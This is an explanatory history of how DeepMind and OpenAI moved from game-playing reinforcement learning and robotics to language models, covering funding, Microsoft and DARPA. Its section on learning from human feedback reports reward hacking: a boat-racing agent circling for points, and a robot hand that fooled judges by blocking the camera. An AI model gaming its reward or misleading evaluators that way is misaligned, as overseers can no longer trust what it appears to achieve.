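Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AI that could at least match people at typical mental tasks. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had designed video games. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, he calls games "a microcosm of something important in real life". Games also offered the clear scores and unlimited practice that suit reinforcement learning, and they attracted publicity. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) puts the audience for DeepMind's most famous match at over 200 million.

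The founders chose games before Google funded them, partly for a theoretical reason. DeepMind's original business plan called the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" influential but mistaken, according to a UX Magazine extract from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Hassabis believed that a machine would have to act, in the real world or in a simulation, to learn what words refer to.

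### Learning the value of an action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes DeepMind's first well-known system, a convolutional network that learned to play Atari games without being given the rules. The network received the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated how much reward would follow each possible joystick action. The reward was the change in the score, simplified during training to plus one, minus one or zero.

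The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible. Rewards further in the future count for less, so each step of delay multiplies them by a number γ slightly below 1. After each action, the basic method, called Q-learning, corrects the old estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

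Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there, and α sets the size of the correction.

In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program values moving left at 5. The move scores nothing, but it leads to a situation where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the move should be worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than the estimate. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4. Over time, many such corrections raise the values of the earlier moves that made it possible to hit a brick.

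There are too many possible screens to store a value for each, so DeepMind trained the network to estimate the values, treating the corrected figure as the right answer. Successive screens look almost the same, and learning from them in order can make training unstable. The program therefore stored its most recent million frames of experience and learned from random samples of them. It began by moving at random, and later still made a tenth of its moves at random to keep exploring.

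According to Hassabis, DeepMind needed months to win a single point at Pong. By the end of 2013, its system had beaten all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and an expert human player on three. DeepMind published results for 49 games in 2015. Hassabis remembers that the system could play all the Atari games about a year after it mastered Pong, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a few remained difficult, and dates success across 57 games to 2020.

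### Self-play, from AlphaGo to AlphaStar

The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many for a computer to search by brute force. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned which moves were plausible from games between human experts. It then improved through self-play, in which a program plays both sides and training makes the winner's moves more likely. Because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, the learner doesn't keep losing, as a beginner would against a master. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

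AlphaGo Zero then learned Go without any human games, starting from random play. In 2017 AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
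3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way.
4. Training brings the network's guesses closer to the moves the search preferred and to the actual result.

AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, so it won by being better at choosing which positions to examine.

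Until then, DeepMind's programs had improved as the company removed human knowledge from them, as Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would predict. But AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, went back to imitating human games before it practised. StarCraft hides much of the map from players. Its strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that only plays the latest version of itself may forget how to beat older ones. DeepMind trained a league of programs, some of them to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 AlphaStar became the first AI system to beat a top professional at the game, according to Google DeepMind.

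### What Google paid and what it received

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, according to Fortune, which adds that Meta had also been interested. Other reports give the price as £400 million, then about $650 million. According to City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, Google wanted to compete with other technology companies that were using machine learning to improve their businesses. The sale gave Hassabis a rich parent company, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) calls the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked.

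DeepMind's British company accounts show how much support it needed. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gives the figures for 2017 and 2018, BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) gives those for 2019, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 gives the later ones.

| Year | Revenue | Result |
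|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £302.2 million loss |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million loss |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million loss |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million profit |

DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019 totalled about £1.25 billion, three times the reported purchase price. Staff cost £398 million in 2018, almost four times that year's revenue. DeepMind's debts had reached £1.04 billion by then, and City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that it owed £883 million of this to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2019 Google waived a loan of £1.1 billion.

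All of DeepMind's 2024 revenue was payment from other Alphabet companies for research, so its later profits do not mean that it had found outside customers. Because those companies also employ its staff and charge it for services, its profit depends largely on how Alphabet moves money between its businesses.

Google got some direct benefits from DeepMind. DeepMind worked on reducing the electricity used in Google's data centres, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists cooling them among the successes of reinforcement learning. DeepMind also created WaveNet, which gave the Google Assistant its voice, but WaveNet learned from recordings of speech and drew little on DeepMind's work with games.

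### Why AlphaFold found users

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most widely used scientific system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists need to know to understand diseases and develop drugs. AlphaFold 2 reached high accuracy in 2020. DeepMind then published predicted structures for 200 million proteins in a free database, and Hassabis says over 3 million researchers use it. He and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

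Biologists had wanted a way to predict protein structures for 50 years, and they could use AlphaFold's predictions without running it themselves. A Go program, by contrast, only produces moves in Go. Game studios usually want computer opponents that are fun to play against, and an unbeatable one is not. To apply the same approach to another problem, a company would first have needed an accurate simulator of that problem, much as each buyer of an expert system had needed a new set of rules.

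The AlphaFold database is free, so its users are not customers. Alphabet hopes to earn money from drug discovery through a separate company, Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold is weak evidence for game-playing as a method. Hassabis presents it as a continuation of AlphaGo, but it learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already measured in laboratories. It is better evidence that Google's patience with DeepMind produced results.

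### From games to Gemini

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had misjudged language models in two ways. He had doubted that a program could learn from text what it is like to lift a glass, but he now thinks language carries more of this kind of experience than he had assumed, partly because the people who rate a model's answers have lived in the physical world. He had also expected human behaviour to be far too varied for text on the internet to capture most of it.

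A former DeepMind researcher argues in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that the laboratory's culture, rather than a lack of money or technical ability, kept it from building the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. DeepMind liked problems that it could "solve", such as Go, but GPT-3 had no equivalent of beating the world champion. DeepMind also valued papers in leading scientific journals, and academic reviewers often dismiss large engineering projects as unoriginal. Nobody knew in 2019 how capable a model would become by learning to predict the internet's text, so building one was a considerable risk. The clear scores that had made games so useful for research may have made it harder for DeepMind to commit to a project that lacked them.

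DeepMind was not far behind. In December 2021 it announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing very large models on specialised subjects, and about as good at logic and mathematics. Two more DeepMind models followed in 2022. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much training text. Sparrow was a chatbot, which DeepMind did not release to the public.

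OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. According to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Mallaby's book, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model as a "code red" mission. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the group that had invented the transformer. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. In a message to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis asked for "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and promised products across Google. DeepMind reported in its accounts that the change had no impact on the company's operations. That may be true of the British legal entity, but the merger did affect the laboratory's work. A year after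 the merger, Pichai announced a further consolidation in *Building for our AI future*.

By August 2026 Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). That month Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the next major Gemini model was months late and that several senior researchers had left. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had led the Atari work, took charge of DeepMind and Gemini and now reports directly to Pichai. Google says Hassabis chose to return to science, but *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as one of two competing explanations.

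Kavukcuoglu says "being at the frontier is priority zero" in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (November 2026). Google had released four new versions of Gemini in recent months, and Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on computing infrastructure. That figure covers all of Alphabet, so it does not show how DeepMind divides its own budget. DeepMind still works on weather prediction, quantum computers and other scientific problems, but these no longer determine its direction.

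### Was the approach starved of money?

Google funded game-playing research generously before 2023. In 2018 alone, DeepMind lost more than fifty times what CIFAR had spent on its neural network programme in ten years. Some of DeepMind's money went to work on proteins, speech and health, but the game projects still had far more support than most AI research has ever received.

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who has spent his career on reinforcement learning, write that game-trained agents "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. A simulator offers a closed problem with one precisely defined reward, while most real problems are open-ended and have several goals that are hard to define. They say researchers largely gave up the approach because language models could do a much wider range of things. Both men had reason to blame a lack of funding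 if they thought it was the cause, but they give these reasons instead. They regret the loss of AlphaZero's ability to discover strategies that no person had taught it.

The method had some success outside games. AlphaProof, which DeepMind developed from AlphaZero, started with about 100,000 mathematical proofs by people and generated 100 million more, using a program that checks each step. Together with another DeepMind system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both mathematics and data centres, results could be measured clearly, with a proof checker or an electricity meter. There is no such measure of whether a letter to a customer is tactful, but language models could do without one because they learned from letters that people had already written.

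The argument that Google deprived game-style reinforcement learning of resources is stronger after 2023, when researchers who wanted to extend it to less well-defined problems probably had to compete with Gemini for computing power. But Google continued to fund reinforcement learning. Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

OpenAI, which had built a system to play the video game Dota 2, turned to language models before DeepMind did. Gopher came after GPT-3, and the merger came after ChatGPT, so the two laboratories did not decide independently. Their shared choice therefore does not show that language models won on merit, even though the laboratories had different funders. DeepMind's researchers had begun building language models before Pichai's demand, probably because the results were good, but competition with OpenAI better explains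 why Google then assigned so much of the laboratory to Gemini.

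## OpenAI's move from games and robots to language models, 2015 to 2023

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba and others. Its early projects looked much like DeepMind's, but it had no rich parent company to cover its losses. By 2023 Microsoft had invested in it, and its main business was language models.

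OpenAI's move to language models is unusually well documented because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines exhibits from Musk's lawyers with emails that OpenAI (2024) published. Each side chose documents that support its own case.

### What OpenAI believed in 2017

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than the key ideas AI still lacked. He also admitted that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". But by June 2017 he thought that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to make hundreds of graphics chips work together on one experiment, so a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

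His main example was Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each Dota experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, although OpenAI was working only on a one-against-one version with very small networks. He expected experiments on the full game to be at least ten times larger. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year.

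Sutskever's June email also called self-play "a key path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. He argued that self-play kept opponents evenly matched and could produce very complex strategies from a game with simple rules. In July he predicted that researchers with enough computing power could find the algorithm for AGI after two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's "credible path" in January 2018, citing Dota and DeepMind's AlphaGo.

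OpenAI already had some evidence for a different approach. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Sutskever and a colleague had reported on a network that learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to. The work took a month on four graphics chips. In his June update to Musk, Sutskever mentioned language only as something that simulated agents might invent.

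Musk, then OpenAI's largest individual donor, does not seem to have encouraged work on language. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Brockman, a defendant, had reason to make Musk look impatient. But Zaremba recalled in a 2021 interview that Musk had suggested Dota because success at such a complicated game would be undeniable.

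### Who would pay for Dota

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, so OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion. The nonprofit actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Musk said in court that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). All the donations together came to about a quarter of what DeepMind spent on staff in 2018 alone.

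Cheap computing made the donations go further. OpenAI first used Amazon's cloud at a large discount. In 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, on terms that required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped that requirement. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft mainly wanted a famous customer for its cloud service, Azure, a purpose almost any ambitious AI project would have served.

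Microsoft paid more attention to OpenAI's work as its cost grew. After OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota in August 2017, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to support the five-on-five version, which would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the internal discussion that followed. One executive calculated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million. Microsoft's publicity staff also understood from Nadella that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Altman suggested bringing reinforcement learning to Xbox games instead, but the Xbox team would not cover the $35 million to $50 million that OpenAI wanted.

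Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics chips). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, would have preferred a project that extended people's abilities. Their reactions suggest fairly clearly that Microsoft had a use in mind for the work it supported, and that beating people at the video game Dota did not serve that use.

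Microsoft's refusal did not end the project, because its competitors were selling the same equipment. OpenAI made a deal with Google for the computing, and in April 2019 its team of five programs, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI's leaders say they realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars. They and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority stake, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, but the others refused. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018 after the proposal failed.

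Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk in an email that OpenAI could not match Google while relying on donations. A for-profit company could raise more, he wrote, but building a product would take attention away from research, and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the cap was larger than most public companies and so not "terribly constraining". A draft of the announcement said OpenAI could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products".

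That July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a commercial licence to its technology and exclusive rights to provide its cloud computing. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the investors' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions about OpenAI's structure.

Less than two years earlier, Microsoft had refused to take a much smaller loss on Dota. Nadella explained the change in a deposition. According to GeekWire's summary, he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to develop its own. Nadella was speaking years later, after language models had succeeded, so hindsight could have influenced his explanation.

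Documents from 2019 partly support him. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes a June email to Nadella and Gates in which Scott expressed alarm at how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. One of his examples was BERT, a Google language model that took Microsoft about six months to copy because its own computers were inadequate. Scott also had a reason that did not depend on language. In a memo to Microsoft's board, described in GeekWire's report on his 2026 testimony, he argued that Azure needed a customer with extremely demanding AI work to show Microsoft what to build.

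Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He argued that OpenAI had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business with Microsoft's help. On May 18 the jury found that he had sued too late. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* points out that the jury did not decide whether he was right. Musk said he would appeal. In notes from November 2017 that became an exhibit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company and felt unable to promise otherwise. They still expected then to reach AGI through self-play. OpenAI's leaders therefore began looking for investors before they had a language model to sell.

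### OpenAI Five, the robot hand and GPT-3

In June 2018 Radford and colleagues published the first GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. Training took a month on eight graphics chips. With a little further training, the model beat specialised systems on many language tests. In a December 2018 email Altman reported "fast progress on language", but he gave more space to Dota and the robot hand. He planned a last Dota tournament, after which OpenAI would treat the basic form of reinforcement learning as "complete". GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages, came in February 2019.

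OpenAI then released three large systems within about a year of each other, and its papers on them allow a rough comparison. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in one day at a million billion calculations per second.

| | OpenAI Five (2019) | Robot hand (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 770 petaflop/s-days | 64 graphics chips and about 29,000 processor cores for several months | About 3,640 petaflop/s-days |
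| Source of data | Over 40,000 years of games against itself | About 13,000 years of practice in simulation | About 300 billion words and word fragments, mostly from the web |
| Result | Beat the world champions and won 99.4 percent of about 7,000 public games | Solved a Rubik's Cube in 20 percent of attempts with the hardest scrambles and 60 percent with easier ones | Translated, answered questions and wrote prose after seeing a few examples |
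| Possible customers | Game studios | Factories and robot makers | Almost any business that works with text |

OpenAI Five mastered only 17 of Dota's more than 100 characters, and its network could do nothing except play Dota. Its training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, was much more widely useful, and OpenAI also used it for the robot hand.

The hand learned entirely in simulation. No simulator gets friction, weight and the behaviour of rubbery fingers exactly right, so OpenAI kept varying them. Whenever the network coped with one range of conditions, the training program widened the range, with the aim that the real world would fall within it. The real hand could keep going with a rubber glove on or with some of its fingers tied together. An ordinary program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the network learned only how to turn them. Nobody would buy a machine for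 this task, and, as with DeepMind's game programs, each new job would have needed its own simulator.

GPT-3 needed nearly five times as much training compute as OpenAI Five. But it could take on a new task from a written description, so one training run could serve many customers. OpenAI began selling access in 2020. By 2021 more than 300 apps used GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat.

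Language models also made the effect of spending more money unusually easy to predict. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's prediction error, known as its loss, changes with computing power C. If model size and data grow in the right proportions, then

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. This is a modest gain for ten times the cost, but the relationship held over a very wide range. OpenAI could therefore estimate how well a larger model would predict text before asking anyone to pay for it. It could not use the formula to predict which new abilities the model would have or what customers would pay for them.

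### Why the robotics team closed

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, revealed this the next June in a podcast, *Wojciech Zaremba — What Could Make AI Conscious?* (Biewald, 2021). He gave two connected reasons (transcript by gwern, *What could make AI conscious?*). The first was that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever data was plentiful, and robotics had too little of it. The team had hoped to get around this with data the system generated itself, as in self-play. The second was that Zaremba had come to believe that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". GPT-3 could learn from text people had already written, but robots had no comparable collection of movements to learn from.

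The figure of 100 was an impression rather than a measurement. Zaremba thought video might eventually fill the gap, but learning from video took far more computing than learning from text, and a large video model might run too slowly to control a robot. He still believed in his team's approach and said a robotics company would have continued with it. OpenAI later returned to robots.

VentureBeat suggested that the closure might also reflect commercial pressure, since robotics is expensive and Microsoft had started to build products on GPT-3. The timing fits, as Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 only a month before the team closed. However, none of the released documents shows Microsoft asking OpenAI to give up robots. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, took the decision as a sign that OpenAI did not consider the market ready. In its own statement, OpenAI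 said that reinforcement learning from human feedback was producing faster progress.

### From safety research to a product

Learning from human feedback began as a way to make reinforcement learning safer. A system that learns from a score may raise it in a way nobody wanted. In 2016 an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried replacing the score with people's judgments.

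In their experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a number r that would predict these choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73 percent of the time. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's. The robot then practises to earn more of this predicted reward, while people compare new clips of its behaviour. It would have been hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

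The experiments also exposed a weakness in relying on human judges. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and the judges rewarded it because it appeared to hold the ball.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019, then to summaries of longer texts. Language models needed something like it because predicting text is different from being helpful. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with a list of similar requests, since such lists occur on the web. In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, which they had trained in three further steps:

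1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning changed the language model to earn more of the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with.

The third step used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that had trained OpenAI Five. OpenAI's work on games therefore contributed directly to its language products, even though the company had stopped working on games.

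People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, people chose InstructGPT's answer about 85 percent of the time. That share fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

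About 40 contractors provided the judgments, so "better" meant what a small group following OpenAI's instructions preferred. Most of the requests came from people using OpenAI's paid service, so customers influenced what the model was trained on as well as providing income.

Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the company's most frequently mentioned goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion, depended on meeting that goal. OpenAI hired more salespeople, three years after its draft announcement had ruled out focusing on commercial products.

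On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT but on conversations. Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology, and two board members learned of it from Twitter. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, and on February 1 OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version.

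### Did Microsoft choose language models?

OpenAI's approach to language models began before Microsoft invested, so the investment cannot have been its source. Radford's work on reviews came first, followed by GPT and GPT-2, and all three were cheap enough for a nonprofit. Microsoft's 2016 discount helped support OpenAI in those years, but Microsoft did not ask for language research in return.

It is also doubtful that GPT-3 was beyond OpenAI's means. Suppose a graphics chip performed 28 trillion calculations a second, a plausible rate for the type OpenAI used. Training GPT-3 would then take one chip about 130,000 days. At $3 an hour, that would cost less than $10 million, which donors or other investors could have paid. The real cost was higher because it included salaries, earlier experiments and failures.

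Microsoft's more important contribution was probably speed. With 600 such chips, the number OpenAI had in 2017, training GPT-3 would have taken seven months. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI had 10,000, enough to finish in about two weeks. Sutskever had argued in 2017 that breakthroughs come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. If he was right, OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 on donations but couldn't have funded the pace of work that followed.

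Microsoft refused OpenAI's request to subsidise its Dota project in 2017, but invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 with language models in mind, three months after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions. This contrast is the strongest evidence that Microsoft affected the choice of approach. It wanted technology that it could put into its own products and that would help it catch up with Google, more than it wanted a spectacular result in games.

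But OpenAI's researchers also had technical reasons to make the same choice. Altman had planned to wind down the main Dota work before Microsoft invested, and Zaremba's argument about data would have applied whoever was paying. Microsoft invested after seeing GPT-2, so it was partly responding to the evidence. Its money is most likely to have mattered at the next stage, when OpenAI was deciding how much staff and computing to give an approach that already looked promising. By 2022 Microsoft's revenue target favoured language models over anything that could not yet earn money, including robots.

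## Robots and world models under DARPA, Google and venture investors, 2004 to 2026

Before OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, Google had bought eight robotics companies and put the best known of them up for sale. DARPA had been paying for robots for much longer. According to Discover's *The Road to Self-Driving Cars Is Full of Speed Bumps*, the agency spent about half a billion dollars on self-driving vehicles over two decades, with slow progress, before it tried offering a prize.

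### DARPA's contests

A defence law for 2001 called for a third of the military's ground vehicles to run without a crew by 2015. Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, recalls that the National Research Council judged this impossible in 2002 and recommended other strategies. DARPA's answer was a race open to people outside the defence industry. DARPA (2014) gives most of these results:

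| Year | Course | First prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | None of 15 vehicles finished, and the best went 7.5 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Five finished, led by Stanford's Stanley in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| 2007 | 60 miles of mock city streets, with traffic | $2 million | Six of 11 finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won |

The second- and third-place teams in 2007 won another $1.5 million, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). This brought DARPA's payments to these winners to $5.5 million, about 1 percent of its earlier spending as reported by Discover. The comparison makes the contests look more cost-effective than they were, because the prizes didn't cover the full cost of the vehicles or the earlier research behind them.

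The Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s steered mainly by camera, and shadows caused it to make errors. Stanley also used lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and so doesn't depend on daylight. Its lidar covered only a short stretch of ground, which Stanley used to train its camera system to pick out similar ground farther ahead. This let the car drive faster than it could with lidar alone. By 2007 teams could use a spinning lidar sensor with 64 lasers that took over a million measurements a second.

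Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired many of the contestants from DARPA's races. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university on a team of about 15. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team in the races, led the project. By October 2010 the cars had driven 140,000 miles, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) described how Google planned to profit as unclear. Established car companies mostly worked on systems that assist a driver, which they could sell sooner. Google tried to build a car that needed no driver, and kept using the detailed maps and lidar from the DARPA races. The project later became Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several American cities. DARPA's contests, which were meant to lead to driverless supply convoys, gave Google the people and much of the technology for this taxi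 service.

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, DARPA launched its next big robot contest, for robots that could work in a disaster area. At the 2015 final, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve and climbing stairs. A team from the South Korean university KAIST won $2 million with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Its robot looked roughly human but had wheels on its knees, because its designer, Jun Ho Oh, did not trust walking on two legs. IEEE Spectrum reported that many rival robots fell while trying to open a door or use a drill. People still controlled the robots remotely, and Physics Today's *Korean team takes top prize in US-sponsored robotics challenge* (2015) described the designs as far from autonomous.

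KAIST, the winning team, had built four robots. Oh estimated that each cost $500,000 to $1 million, so together they cost at least as much as the prize. The team also burned out several motors while practising the robot's exit from a car.

### Google buys robot companies and sells one

*Google makes 8 big robotic investments* (Tobe, 2013) reported that Google bought eight robotics companies in the second half of 2013. Andy Rubin, who had created the Android phone software, ran the new division. The purchases included Schaft, a Japanese company that won a preliminary round of the disaster contest, and Boston Dynamics, known for walking robots developed largely with DARPA's money. Robohub's *Google buys up robotics companies from DRC* (2013) reported that Rubin had manufacturing and logistics in mind. He called the project a "moonshot" and expected no solid results for several years.

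Rubin left in October 2014, and by March 2016 Boston Dynamics was for sale. Vanian (2016), in *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company*, relays Bloomberg's explanation that Alphabet's executives saw no marketable product in the next few years. Google's publicity staff also worried that people found the robots "terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". Tobe (2016), in *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale*, reports that a Google robotics director who wanted to build a cheap four-legged robot with Boston Dynamics complained of "a bit of a brick wall".

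The Japanese company SoftBank agreed to buy Boston Dynamics and Schaft in June 2017. Neither side disclosed the price, and estimates of what Google had paid for Boston Dynamics range from $60 million plus stock options to $500 million, so it is unclear whether Google lost money.

Google could have afforded to wait. It was covering DeepMind's much larger losses at the time and had been paying for self-driving cars since 2009. *SoftBank buys robotics leader Boston Dynamics from Alphabet* (Kageyama, 2017) reports Alphabet's statement that it remained interested in helping robots learn from experience. Such research could use Google's computers and deep learning staff, while Boston Dynamics' main strength was building machines. The sale therefore looks partly like a choice between approaches to robotics, though the quarrels and the loss of Rubin might have been enough on their own to cause it.

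### The data gap

Lack of data was one of Zaremba's reasons for closing OpenAI's robotics team. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that robot data, unlike web text, does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. The most useful moments, such as a slipping grip or a near collision, are the least likely to appear in a recording of a successful attempt.

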